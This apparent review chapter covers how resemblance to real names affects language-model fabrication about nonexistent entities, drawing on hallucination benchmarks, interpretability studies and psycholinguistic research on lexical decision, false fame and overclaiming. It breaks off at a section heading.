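# Resemblance to Real Names and Fabrication About Nonexistent Entities in Language Models

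## Made-up names and how to measure their resemblance to real ones

A large language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on a very large body of training text. People sometimes ask these models about names that don't belong to anything real, such as a half-remembered name for a software package, a misspelling of an athlete's name, or the name of an invented disease. The training text describes nothing by that name, but the model can still produce an answer that reads like any other. Researchers call this hallucination. One hypothesis is that a made-up name is more likely to lead to hallucination the more it resembles real names in the training text.

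In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models a request from a programmer on a deadline who needed the package dotenv-vault-lite to load settings from a file. No package of that name exists on npm, the public registry for shared JavaScript code. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, still returned an install command, sample code, configuration options and a security tip, written like documentation for a real product. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this prompt.

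DeepSeek-V3.2's answer is a fabrication because it gives specific details about a nonexistent entity as if it were real. A nonexistent entity is a person, place, product, event or concept that a name seems to refer to but that does not exist. A model can also abstain by declining, admitting a lack of knowledge or questioning whether the thing exists. Or it can substitute by answering about a similar real entity, such as the real package dotenv, with or without telling the user. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, give the example of "deathinducing excitation", a phrase they assembled from parts of real terms. A model asked about it may explain the death-inducing signaling complex instead, without saying so. The explanation may well be accurate, but the user is likely to miss that it is about something else.

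Nonexistent entities make unusually clean tests. When a model gets a real person's birthday wrong, the grader has to know the right date, and the error might come from a bad source or a mix-up between two people. A person who never lived has no birthday, so any date is wrong by construction. Jung and Gonen built their benchmark of 62,411 invented terms and names on this principle. They score a model by its hallucination rate:

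hallucination rate = (responses that do not abstain) / (all responses)

The rate depends on what counts as abstaining, and studies define this differently. Dasu and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model warns that a package may not exist but writes the code anyway, or when it solves a different task without saying so. They count correcting a misspelled package name as a right answer. Jung and Gonen count an open substitution ("you may mean...") as an abstention. They do the same when a model declines to give a date but still implies that the thing exists, which many readers would call a failure. The same rate in two studies may therefore describe quite different behaviour.

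The hypothesis borrows from psychology the finding that people are slower and less accurate at rejecting made-up words that resemble many real ones. Three accounts of fabrication bear on it. The familiarity view holds that a model refuses by default, but a name resembling a known one can falsely trigger an internal recognition signal that turns the refusal off. According to the ordinary-name view, the name need not resemble a known one, because models comply with whatever looks routine and refuse only what looks suspicious. According to the question-and-training view, the main causes are questions that assume the entity exists and, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, training and grading that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Resemblance to known names is itself a cause only in the familiarity view.

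### What happens inside a model

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word, and replaces each with a number. A common name such as Jordan is likely to be one token, while Joordan probably splits into several. A one-letter change can therefore alter the model's input far more than it alters how the word looks.

For every token, the model computes a probability given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole string:

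p(t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × ... × p(tₙ | t₁, ..., tₙ₋₁)

For example, suppose a model gives Michael a probability of 0.01 at the start of a text, and Jordan 0.05 after Michael. The full name then has a probability of 0.0005, or −7.6 as a natural logarithm. If the surname Batkin splits into "Bat" at 0.0002 and "kin" at 0.05, Michael Batkin has a probability of one in ten million, or −16.1 as a logarithm. In the chapters that follow, name probability means this quantity. Longer names tend to score lower because more factors are multiplied together, so a fair comparison has to match names on length or divide the logarithm by the number of tokens.

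A language model passes text through a stack of layers before making a prediction. At each layer, every token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that the next layer revises. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) read the state at the last token of a name, because the early layers combine the parts of the name there. A familiarity signal is any measurable internal state that differs between entities that appeared in the model's training data and entities that did not.

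Researchers look for such signals with two main tools. A probe is a simple classifier: they feed it internal states from real and made-up names, and it learns a weight for each number in the state so that the weighted sum comes out high for one group and low for the other. A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a state x as a sum of a few active features out of many:

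x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + aₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction belonging to one feature, each a is that feature's current strength (zero for nearly all features), and b is a constant. Researchers work out what each feature responds to by checking which texts activate it.

A probe or feature that separates real names from made-up ones shows only that the information is present in the model. Researchers test whether behaviour depends on that information by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction d to the internal state x, giving x + αd, and observing what changes. Ferrando and colleagues asked one of Google's Gemma 2 models about a made-up basketball player, Wilson Brown, and it refused to answer. When they strengthened a feature that normally responds to known entities, the model invented details about him.

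Studies usually report how well a score separates two groups as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a random member of one group, say the made-up names, scores higher than a random member of the other. For example, three made-up names and three real ones can be paired in nine ways. If the made-up name scores higher in eight of those pairs, the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

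### Measures of resemblance

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Dividing by the length of the longer string puts short and long names on one scale. "Michael Jordan" has 14 characters, including the space. "Michael Jorden" is one substitution away, which gives 1/14, or 0.07. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses "Michael Batkin" as an unknown name to test Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is five substitutions from "Michael Jordan", because only the final n of the surname matches, which gives 5/14, or 0.36. The two names still share a whole first name, which a count of shared name parts captures directly.

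| Name | Edits from "Michael Jordan" | Normalised | Shared name parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jorden | 1 | 0.07 | first name |
| Michael Joordan | 1 | 0.07 | first name |
| Michael Batkin | 5 | 0.36 | first name |
| Wilson Brown | 10 | 0.71 | none |
| Jordan Michael | 12 | 0.86 | both, in reverse order |

By edit distance, Jordan Michael is further from Michael Jordan than Wilson Brown is, although any reader would judge it closer. Counting shared parts ignores similarities in spelling, so it treats Jorden, Joordan and Batkin alike, although the first two look like typing errors. Software names cause similar problems. Dasu and colleagues invented a package called serde_ultra for the programming language Rust, where serde is a real and widely used package. Six of the invented name's eleven characters are additions, which gives a normalised distance of 0.55, but a programmer would read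 it as an extension of serde.

Psychologists more often measure a string's neighbourhood size, or Coltheart's N, which is the number of real words that differ from it by one letter. For example, "tave" is a pseudoword, a string that follows a language's spelling and sound patterns without being a word, and its neighbours include cave, gave, have, pave, save, wave, take, tale and tape. *Orthographic uncertainty*, an article in The Mental Lexicon, restates the classic definition, which allows only substitutions. Under this definition, Jorden is a neighbour of Jordan, but Joordan is not, although it is also one edit away.

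Long words almost never have a neighbour in this strict sense, so N is close to useless for them, and full names are even longer. In *Moving beyond Coltheart's N*, Yarkoni, Balota and Yap (2008) proposed a replacement, OLD20, the average edit distance from a string to its 20 closest words. A low value means that many words are spelled similarly to the string. OLD20 gives a usable number for any string, but like N it needs a reference list. A dictionary serves reasonably well for human readers, but the right list for a language model would be the names in its training text, which most developers do not publish. The measure would presumably also have to weight famous names above obscure ones, which neither N nor OLD20 does.

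Embedding similarity compares names by how they are used rather than how they are spelled. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or phrase, built so that expressions with related uses get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them. Ferrando and colleagues used altered titles such as "Turquoise Submarine", for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and "20 Angry Men", for the film *12 Angry Men*. The film title is two edits from the original (a normalized distance of 0.17) and the song title is eight (0.42). Both would probably be much closer to the originals by embedding similarity than by edit distance, since one colour or number replaces another. Jung and Gonen also use embeddings for a different purpose, to measure how well the words within a single made-up name go together.

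A made-up name can even become less probable as it gets closer to a real one. After "Michael Jord", a model that has learned the basketball player's name will give most of its probability to "an" and very little to "en". Michael Jorden differs from the real name by only one letter, and the real name's fame makes that ending improbable. An ordinary made-up name such as Wilson Brown has no similarly improbable ending.

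### Closeness to one name, closeness to many, and looking right

These measures capture different properties, which are easy to confuse when discussing the hypothesis. A made-up name can be close to one known name, close to many known names, or well formed for its kind. Michael Joordan is close to one very famous name, but the double o makes the surname odd in English. Wilson Brown isn't close to any one famous name, but a very large number of real people have the first name Wilson or the surname Brown.

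Scientific names show that a name can be well formed without being close to any particular real name. Microbiologists name species in a rigid international format, and Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* points out that even a newly coined name should therefore look right at a glance. A fake name only has to follow the same format. Similarly, bixonimania, a disease that a Swedish researcher made up, has an ending from medical vocabulary, but the whole word is several letters away from any familiar one.

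Edit distance to a particular name, shared parts and similarity to a source name measure closeness to one known name, while neighbourhood size and OLD20 measure closeness to many. Well-formedness is harder to measure. Name probability is the usual proxy, but it also rises when the string is a name the model has memorised. *Orthographic uncertainty* proposes a family of measures of how typical a word's form is, based on entropy, a mathematical measure of unpredictability. Jung and Gonen instead had two fluent English speakers rate how well formed 50 terms seemed, some invented and some real but rare. The two agreed hardly more than chance would predict (a weighted kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so non-experts' ratings are a weak measure of well-formedness for technical vocabulary.

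The distinction determines what a result can prove. If models fabricate more about names with high name probability, the finding fits both the familiarity view and the ordinary-name view, since such names tend to be both well formed and close to real ones. Swapping a letter in famous names creates the reverse problem, because the swap often makes the names less well formed too. Names that are very close to real ones might lead to substitution rather than fabrication, since a model can treat Michael Jorden as a typo and answer about Michael Jordan.

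### Checking that a name refers to nothing

A test of this kind fails if the supposedly made-up entity exists. Jung and Gonen generated 109,573 candidate terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. They then searched Dolma v1.7, a corpus of 3.4 billion documents, for exact matches in four capitalization patterns. They discarded 31,001 candidates (28%) as a result, more than 5,000 of which occurred over a thousand times each.

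An exact search can still miss names that appear in a different spelling or word form, or that are too recent for Dolma, which stops in 2023. When Jung and Gonen rechecked 2,260 of their surviving names, a web search flagged 4.6% as existing, and 6.9% appeared in the corpus under a variant wording. The 6.9% is an upper estimate because some variants named a different thing. Dropping either group barely changed the hallucination rates.

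A deeper problem is that a phrase can appear in no document and still describe something real. One of the benchmark's made-up terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader can work out a sensible meaning for the phrase. The principle that every detail given about a made-up term must be wrong therefore holds less reliably for compound terms like this than for an invented person or package.

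Where an official list exists, a lookup is far more decisive. For example, one can check whether the npm registry lists dotenv-vault-lite. Dasu and colleagues attach a note to each prompt recording why nobody can satisfy it, for instance that a package has never appeared in the relevant registry. But the result holds only for the day of the lookup, since anyone may register an unused name. Attackers do this to publish malicious code under names that models tend to invent. Public registries also omit companies' private packages, and most kinds of things have no registry. People are the hardest case, because somebody called Wilson Brown surely exists, and the claim has to be the narrower one that no basketball player has that name.

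A nonexistent entity is also different from one the model doesn't know. Ferrando and colleagues took players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and classed an entity as unknown when the model got every tested fact about it wrong. Those entities are real, so a signal that responds to them tracks what the model has failed to learn. It may or may not respond the same way to invented entities.

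Web search covers recent and obscure things better than a fixed corpus, but people can plant evidence on the web. Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg, who made up the disease bixonimania, told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she spread the word through blogs and unreviewed preprints. The preprints named a nonexistent university, thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and stated in the methods section that the whole study was made up. Chatbots still began to suggest the condition after ruling out more likely ones, and a peer-reviewed journal article later cited it as an emerging disorder. After that, a web search for bixonimania would have turned up a source that looked respectable.

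## How people judge made-up words and names

Psychologists have long studied how people react to made-up words using the lexical decision task, in which a person sees a string of letters and decides as fast as possible whether it is a word. Yap, Sibley and colleagues (2014) point out in *Responding to Nonwords in the Lexical Decision Task* that researchers have mostly used the made-up strings as a contrast to the real words, and still know less about how people reject a nonword than about how they accept a word. The resemblance hypothesis is nevertheless based on a finding from the made-up strings.

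### One trial of lexical decision

*Orthographic Processing in Visual Word Recognition* (Grainger and Jacobs, 1996) used a typical procedure. A mark appeared in the centre of a screen for half a second. Half a second after it vanished, a string of letters appeared and stayed until the participant pressed one of two keys, for "a French word" or "not a French word". Participants were asked to respond quickly and accurately. In one experiment, 25 psychology students judged 40 real four-letter words and 40 pseudowords. They took 606 milliseconds on average to accept a real word and wrongly rejected 7.7% of the real words.

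The computer records which key the person pressed and how long it took. A slow "no" or a false "yes" to a pseudoword is therefore a sign of difficulty, and the false "yes" looks more like a language model's mistake. Most experiments use pseudowords because random letters are too easy to reject. *Unfolding Visual Lexical Decision in Time* had participants answer by moving a mouse, and they made more errors on pseudowords than on any other kind of string, but few on common words or plain strings of letters. This suggests that people have trouble rejecting only the nonwords that look like words.

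Effects on response times are small relative to the noise. *Non-Decision Time Effects in the Lexical Decision Task* (Donkin, Heathcote and colleagues, 2009) puts the usual gap between common and rare words at 60 to 80 milliseconds, while response times typically have a standard deviation of more than 100. Researchers need many trials to detect such a gap, so several groups have built very large collections. *The English Lexicon Project* (Balota, Yap and colleagues, 2007) gathered lexical decisions on 40,481 words and 40,481 nonwords from 816 people at six universities. Each person gave about 3,400 responses, or roughly 34 per string. The British Lexicon Project used far fewer people but gave each one many more trials. *How trial-to-trial learning shapes mappings in the mental lexicon* (Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen, 2022) describes it as having 78 participants, about 28,000 words and as many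 nonwords.

### Many neighbours make a "no" slower

Coltheart, Davelaar, Jonasson and Besner (1977), in *Access to the Internal Lexicon*, found that people took longer to reject pseudowords with many neighbours than pseudowords with few. The number of neighbours made no reliable difference for real words.

The pseudoword result has mostly held up, with one exception that Grainger and Jacobs discuss. Sally Andrews replicated it in 1989, but in 1992 found no effect of neighbourhood size after matching the pseudowords on how common their letter pairs were. This suggested that common letter pairs, rather than neighbours, had caused the delay. Yet in Andrews's next experiment, the frequency of the letter pairs had no effect either. Neighbours and well-formedness go together in pseudowords, as they do in names, and even psychologists with full control over their materials had trouble separating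 their effects.

Grainger and Jacobs suspected that the effect of neighbours depends on which words they are. Their 40 pseudowords had either few neighbours (2.3 on average) or many (7.7). Half of each group had at least one very common neighbour, occurring more than 100 times per million words of text. The other half had only neighbours that occur at most 50 times per million. The number of neighbours made a difference only when all of them were uncommon. In that case, students rejected pseudowords with many neighbours more slowly and made more errors on them. Overall, students rejected pseudowords with a very common neighbour faster and more accurately.

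A second experiment with 25 students held the total at about eight neighbours and varied how many were common. Having one common neighbour rather than none did not change response times significantly, but having three or more made people faster. This matters when applying the idea to names, because the most obvious way to make a name resemble a known one is to alter one famous name.

The large datasets show the same pattern. Yap and colleagues analysed responses to almost 37,000 nonwords from the English Lexicon Project, each made by altering a real word. People were slower to reject nonwords that had more neighbours or whose nearest words were closer by edit distance. They were faster when the original word was common. The sample is too large for the neighbour effect to be a quirk of a few dozen hand-picked items, but a correlation across items can't fully separate the effect of neighbours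 from that of letter patterns.

A string that is not a word can still occur in text, presumably as a surname, a brand or a typing error. *A word or two about nonwords* reports that nonwords are harder to reject when they occur more often, while real words are easier to accept. Semantic neighbourhood density, a measure of how many words have a similar pattern of use, has the same effects. Exposure to a nonword therefore makes it seem more like a word. Exposure to the word it came from has the opposite effect, because it makes the mismatch easier to detect. Studies of language models rarely separate these two kinds of frequency.

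The effects on real words are less settled. Andrews reviewed the conflicting results in *The effect of orthographic similarity on lexical retrieval* (1997) and argued that they conflict less than researchers had claimed. Neighbours consistently help people respond to words in lexical decision and reading aloud. Andrews attributes apparent exceptions, at least in English, to guessing strategies or unusual sets of stimuli. Competition from more common neighbours appears more often in French and Spanish.

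Grainger and Jacobs worked in French and did find competition. They gave the same 60 uncommon five-letter words to separate groups of 30 students under different conditions. A single neighbour more common than the word itself slowed people down in every version of lexical decision. Extra neighbours speeded them up only when the pseudowords were less wordlike, or when the instructions put speed ahead of accuracy. The effect of a word's neighbours therefore depends on what else is in the test and what the person is trying to do.

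### Sound-alikes and swapped letters

A pseudohomophone is a made-up string that sounds like a real word when read aloud. Stefanova and Scheepers give the example WAWK, which people find harder to reject than a nonword that doesn't sound like one. Spelling measures can miss this resemblance. BRANE is two edits away from BRAIN, so it doesn't count as a neighbour, but the two sound the same.

Readers can apparently adjust how much they rely on sound. In *Phonological recoding and lexical access*, Coltheart, Besner and colleagues tested real words that have a sound-alike partner, such as SAIL and SALE. The partner affected response times when the nonwords in the experiment were strings like SLINT, but not when they were strings like BRANE, which sounds like BRAIN. This is probably because sound doesn't help people tell words from nonwords when both sound like words, so they rely on spelling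 instead.

Swapping adjacent letters in a word also produces a near miss. PENICL and EPNCIL are each one such swap away from PENCIL, which counts as two edits under the definition of edit distance used here. Yet people take longer to reject PENICL, because a swap in the middle is harder to see than one at the start. *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex can explain jumbled word reading* proposes that the time to reject a nonword is inversely proportional to its visual distance from the nearest stored word. This rule uses only the closest word, whereas neighbourhood size counts all the close ones. Both could be right, since a pseudoword such as VILL has many close words and PENICL has one extremely close one.

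Made-up words that closely resemble real ones fool people under time pressure, but rarely for long. Someone who reads PENICL in an email recognizes a misspelling of "pencil" and keeps reading. They understand the message even though they know the string isn't a word. A language model does the equivalent when it corrects a typo and answers about the intended thing. Lexical decision tasks can't record this response because they only let people choose "word" or "not a word".

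Spotting an error in a word requires knowing the correct form precisely. Llompart (2021), in *Lexical and Phonetic Influences on the Phonolexical Encoding of Difficult Second-Language Contrasts*, studied German learners of English, whose native language lacks the vowel in "cat". The learners had to reject spoken nonwords such as "lamon", which is "lemon" with the "cat" vowel in place of the correct one. A learner who doesn't remember the vowel in "lemon" precisely may accept "lamon" as the real word. By analogy, one could expect a language model to catch an altered letter in a famous name but miss the same alteration in an obscure one.

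### Neighbours of spoken words

Speech has neighbourhoods too. Luce and Pisoni (1998), in *Recognizing Spoken Words*, defined a neighbour as a word that differs by adding, removing or replacing one speech sound. They proposed that a heard word competes with its neighbours, each weighted by how common it is:

chance of identifying the word = (S × F) / (S × F + sum of Sⱼ × Fⱼ over all neighbours)

S is how well the sound supports the word, F is the word's frequency, and Sⱼ and Fⱼ are the same quantities for neighbour j. For example, if S is 0.5 and F is 2, the word's own term is 1. Two neighbours with Sⱼ of 0.1 and Fⱼ of 2 together add 0.4, so the chance of identifying the word is 1/1.4, or 71%. Ten such neighbours add 2, and the chance falls to 33%.

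In experiments, people recognised spoken words more slowly and less accurately when the words had many neighbours, meaning similar-sounding words. Studies of printed English usually find the opposite for real words, with neighbours tending to help. Nonwords with many neighbours take longer to reject in both speech and print, so the nonword result is the more dependable one to apply to language models.

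Later work supports the competition account but shows that the number of neighbours is not all that matters. In *Priming Lexical Neighbors of Spoken Words*, Goldinger, Luce and Pisoni (1989) found that people had more trouble recognising a word when they had just heard an uncommon word that sounded similar, as the account predicts. In *The spread of the phonological neighborhood influences spoken word recognition*, Vitevitch compared three-sound words with equal numbers of neighbours. People responded faster when changing only two of the three sounds could produce another word than when changing any of them could. Two names with the same number of look-alikes might similarly differ in how easily they are confused, depending on whether the look-alikes all share a surname or vary in every part.

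### The multiple read-out model

Grainger and Jacobs used a computer simulation, the multiple read-out model, to explain why it is harder to say that a string is not a word when it resembles many real words. The model has a unit for every letter in each position and a unit for every word. Each letter in a string activates the units for all words that have that letter in the same position. The word units also inhibit one another, so a strong match suppresses weaker ones.

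The simulation tracks three quantities as time passes, each with its own threshold:

- the activity of the single most active word unit, with threshold M
- the summed activity of all word units, with threshold Σ
- the time since the string appeared, with a deadline T

The response is "yes" if either kind of activity reaches its threshold before the deadline, and "no" otherwise. Reaching M means identifying a particular word. Reaching Σ is a fast guess that the string is probably a word, because so much is active, even though no particular word has been identified. The simulation produces errors because all three thresholds vary randomly from trial to trial.

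Two of the thresholds also adjust to the string. High summed activity early on is a sign of a real word, so Σ, the summed activity needed for a "yes", drops and T, the deadline for a "no", moves later. Grainger and Jacobs illustrate this with FLUR and VILL. FLUR resembles only a few words, so summed activity stays low and the simulation gives a "no" at the normal deadline. VILL partly activates "will", "bill", "hill", "kill" and many more. The summed activity may cross the lowered Σ, producing a false "yes". If it doesn't, the "no" comes late because the deadline has moved. The same process speeds up a correct "yes" to the real word SILL, so a large neighbourhood can help with words and hurt with pseudowords.

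Inhibition between word units explains the odd finding that people reject pseudowords faster when several of their neighbours are common words. A very common word starts with more activity and suppresses the others more strongly, so in the simulation these pseudowords produce less total activity early on and are rejected sooner. Without inhibition between words, total activity would rise with the frequency of the neighbours, and the simulation would predict slower rejection. A simpler explanation is that people retrieve the common word and quickly notice the mismatch. Grainger and Jacobs argue against the established versions of that idea, in which people check candidate words one by one, because more common neighbours should mean more checking and slower rejection.

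The simulation matched the data closely. In the first pseudoword experiment, for example, its times correlated at 0.95 with people's times across seven kinds of response. But seven averages are not many, and Grainger and Jacobs changed Σ and T between experiments to reproduce changes in people's behaviour. More convincing evidence comes from several effects whose direction they derived in advance, such as a stronger benefit from neighbours when people hurry.

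The deadline turned out to be the weak part. If people say "no" only once time has run out, a "no" should generally come later than a "yes". Experiments in *A diffusion model account of criterion shifts in the lexical decision task* varied the proportion of words and nonwords and the pressure to respond quickly, and produced conditions that a deadline cannot explain. Grainger, Dufau and Ziegler, in *A new model of lexical decision*, accepted the criticism and replaced the deadline while keeping the rest. In a related proposal, Dufau, Grainger and Ziegler, in *How to say "no" to a nonword*, let two responses compete, with the input to "no" defined by subtraction:

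input to "no" = constant − evidence for a word

People set the constant during the first few trials, based on how wordlike the strings seem. Here a wordlike string weakens the "no" as well as delaying it. The familiarity view describes language models similarly, with recognition suppressing a refusal that the model would otherwise give.

### The diffusion model

The diffusion model is now the more popular way to explain lexical decisions, according to *Seeing Things From Different Angles*. It is a general theory of quick choices between two options, which Ratcliff, Gomez and McKoon applied to lexical decision in 2004. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) review how it accounts for accuracy and the whole spread of response times, including those of errors.

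Donkin and colleagues describe a process in which a person first reads the string and looks it up in memory, which yields some amount of evidence. A running total of evidence then starts between two boundaries, "nonword" at 0 and "word" at a. It moves toward one of them at an average speed v, the drift rate, but with random variation. When the total reaches a boundary, the person gives that response. The time for reading, memory lookup and pressing the key is added separately.

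In this model, resemblance to real words affects the drift rate. *On the Dissociation of Word/Nonword Repetition Effects in Lexical Decision* treats drift as a single measure of a string's "wordness", which combines its spelling, sound and meaning. The total moves quickly towards "word" for a common word such as HOUSE, and quickly towards "nonword" for random consonants. A wordlike pseudoword has a drift rate that is negative but close to zero, so the total takes longer to reach a boundary and the jitter has more chance to carry it over the wrong one.

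A simplified version, which starts midway and ignores variation between trials, gives exact formulas. With s for the amount of jitter and k = |v| × a / s²:

share of errors = 1 / (1 + eᵏ)

mean decision time = (a / 2|v|) × (eᵏ − 1) / (eᵏ + 1)

The table uses a = 0.12 and s = 0.1, which are typical values. The drift rate of −0.30 in the first row is about what Donkin and colleagues estimated for pseudowords. The other two rows are invented examples of increasingly wordlike strings.

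| Drift rate | False "word" responses | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 3% | 189 ms |
| −0.15 | 14% | 287 ms |
| −0.05 | 35% | 350 ms |

Slow "no" responses and false "yes" responses thus have the same cause, and both problems get worse as the string becomes more wordlike. But false "yes" responses can also increase because a person is readier to say "yes", even if the string is no more wordlike. Suppose the person expects mostly words, so the total starts two-thirds of the way up instead of midway. With the drift rate still at −0.30, false "yes" responses rise from 3% to 9%.

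How wordlike a string seems also depends on the other strings in the task. Donkin and colleagues refitted data from two nearly identical experiments by Ratcliff's group, one with pseudowords and one with random letter strings. Random strings had a drift rate of −0.37, against −0.30 for pseudowords. Uncommon words were easier to identify as words among random strings, where their drift rate was 0.33, nearly as high as the 0.39 for common words in that experiment. Among pseudowords, the drift rate for uncommon words was only 0.23.

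Donkin and colleagues mainly criticized Ratcliff, Gomez and McKoon for explaining the difference between common and rare words through drift alone. That explanation underestimated the difference among people's fastest responses. Across nine experiments, common words were 27 milliseconds faster than rare words among these responses, but the fitted model gave a difference of only 16. The model's estimate was too small in all 19 fits they checked. Letting the time outside the decision vary as well corrected most of the error. In one experiment, this time was 428 milliseconds for common words, 451 for rare words and 461 for pseudowords. People may therefore be slow to reject pseudowords partly because they search memory for longer, not only because the evidence is misleading.

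The multiple read-out model derives wordlikeness from the neighbours, whereas the diffusion model, as Heitmeier and colleagues observe, takes it as given. Researchers estimate the diffusion model's drift rate from the responses. The model therefore fits well with the finding that neighbours slow rejection, but it would fit equally well if common letter patterns caused the slowing.

### Claims to know what does not exist

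Repetition alone can make a nonword seem more like a word. In *On the Dissociation of Word/Nonword Repetition Effects in Lexical Decision*, people judged whether strings were words in two blocks, with some strings appearing in both. They accepted repeated words faster but rejected repeated nonwords more slowly, even after correctly rejecting them once. The fitted drift rates accounted for most of both effects.

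People can mistake a familiar name for a famous one. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko (1989) had people read a list of names such as Sebastian Weisdorf and told them that nobody on the list was famous. The participants later took a test in which they judged whether names were famous. It mixed the names they had read with new nonfamous names and the names of famous people. Those who took the test immediately called the old nonfamous names famous less often than the new ones, because they knew that any name they remembered from the list was not famous. Those who took it a day later called the old nonfamous names famous more often than the new ones. They had forgotten where they had seen the old names, but the names still felt familiar, and they attributed this to fame.

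Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) produced the same false fame effect without the delay by distracting people while they read the names, which weakened their memory of the list. People make the error only when a name feels familiar and they can't remember why. The error also depends on what people expect of a famous name. Banaji and Greenwald (1995) later found a larger effect for men's names than for women's, apparently because participants needed less familiarity to believe that a man was famous.

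False fame is arguably a better analogy for language models than lexical decision, since it involves names and a judgement about the person named. But in the false fame experiments, a name feels familiar because people have already seen that exact name. A made-up name used to test a language model should appear nowhere in the training text, so any familiarity has to come from its parts or from similar names. The false fame experiments don't show that resemblance alone is enough to produce the effect.

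Paulhus, Harms, Bruce and Lysy (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, gave people a questionnaire that asked how familiar they were with 150 people, events, products and ideas, one in five of which did not exist. The science items included the invented terms "plates of parallax", "ultra-lipid" and "cholarine" alongside real ones such as "plate tectonics" and "photon". The invented terms look like scientific vocabulary, and "plates of parallax" shares a word stem with "plate tectonics".

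Because the list contains both real and invented items, the scoring can separate knowledge from a general habit of saying yes. H is the share of real items that a person claims to know, F is the share of invented items, and z converts a share into its position on a standard normal curve:

accuracy: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

For example, someone who claims to know 80% of the real items and 20% of the invented ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Someone who claims 95% and 50% has almost the same d′, 1.64, but a c of −0.82. The two are about equally good at telling real items from invented ones, but the second claims to know two and a half times as many invented ones. Paulhus and colleagues found that the bias score correlated with other measures of self-enhancement and was independent of cognitive ability. It remained valid even when they warned people that some items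 were fake.

A hallucination rate contains only the false-alarm rate, F. A model may fabricate a lot because it can't tell made-up names from real ones, or because it answers regardless. Distinguishing these explanations requires the matching rate for real names. The familiarity view is mainly about how well models tell real names from made-up ones, while the question-and-training view is largely about their bias toward answering.

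Overclaiming is very common. David Dunning reported in *We Are All Confident Idiots* (2014) that about 90% of respondents in one study claimed some knowledge of at least one of nine fictitious concepts. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning studied who overclaims most. In their first study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). The more people thought they knew about personal finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms.

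The pattern also appeared in biology, with terms such as "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual", and it held even when people were warned that some terms were made up. To test whether feeling like an expert was a cause, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz, others a hard one and others none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and then claimed more knowledge of American towns that don't exist. Everyone saw the same fake towns, so the difference came from how people saw themselves, which no measure of a name's resemblance to real ones would have captured.

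The wording of a question can do the same. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, Bishop, Oldendick, Tuchfarber and Bennett (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. There was no such act, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. "Public Affairs Act" is an ordinary name for a law, and the question was worded as if the act existed, so the result fits both the ordinary-name view and the question-and-training view.

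### What a borrower could predict

Applied to language models and made-up names, the human findings suggest several predictions:

1. Models should fabricate more often about names that have many similar real names than about names that have few. For a fair test, the two groups need to be equally long and equally well formed, since letter patterns could otherwise explain a difference.
2. When a model does abstain on a name with many neighbours, it should do so less readily. A standard language model does the same amount of computation for each token, so there is no direct equivalent of a slow key press. Substitutes would be the probability the model gives to the beginning of an abstaining answer, or how much it writes in its reasoning before abstaining.
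3. Very close forms such as Michael Jorden should be an exception, because a model can recognise them as misspellings. Fabrication would then rise with resemblance up to a point and fall again, which a study that fits a straight line could mistake for no effect.
4. Alterations of famous names should be easier to catch than equally close alterations of obscure ones. This follows from the faster rejection of pseudowords with common neighbours, and from the need to know the right form well.
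5. Anything that makes a "yes" more likely in general should raise fabrication about every name, whatever it resembles. In people, expectations, hurry and a sense of expertise all do this.

The first three are the core of the borrowed hypothesis. The fourth complicates it, because fame makes a name more familiar but also makes errors in it more noticeable. The question-and-training view also predicts the fifth, so confirming it would not support the claim about resemblance. Researchers can test whether models share the human pattern by giving them pseudowords directly, though a match would show only that models and people judge word forms similarly.

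The biggest difference between lexical decision and a language model's fabrication is that lexical decision only measures whether people accept a form, whereas the model also invents facts. Someone who presses "word" for VILL has made a mistake about spelling but hasn't said what a vill is. If the experimenter asked for a definition, many people would presumably notice their error. Overclaiming studies are slightly closer to fabrication, but they also mostly collect ratings rather than details.

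Lexical decision also has no real counterpart to a name such as Wilson Brown. In that task, "word" is the right answer for any string in the dictionary. With names, a person or a model can correctly judge that the name is plausible and still be wrong to say that Wilson Brown had a basketball career.

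## First view: a familiar-seeming name turns off refusal

On the familiarity view, a model declines to answer when it does not recognise a name and makes up facts when it falsely recognises one. The best evidence for this view comes from two studies of models' internal workings, one by Ferrando and colleagues on Google's Gemma 2 and one by Anthropic on its own Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both found internal signals that differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, and both made a model invent facts about an unknown person by changing those signals.

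### Features for known and unknown entities

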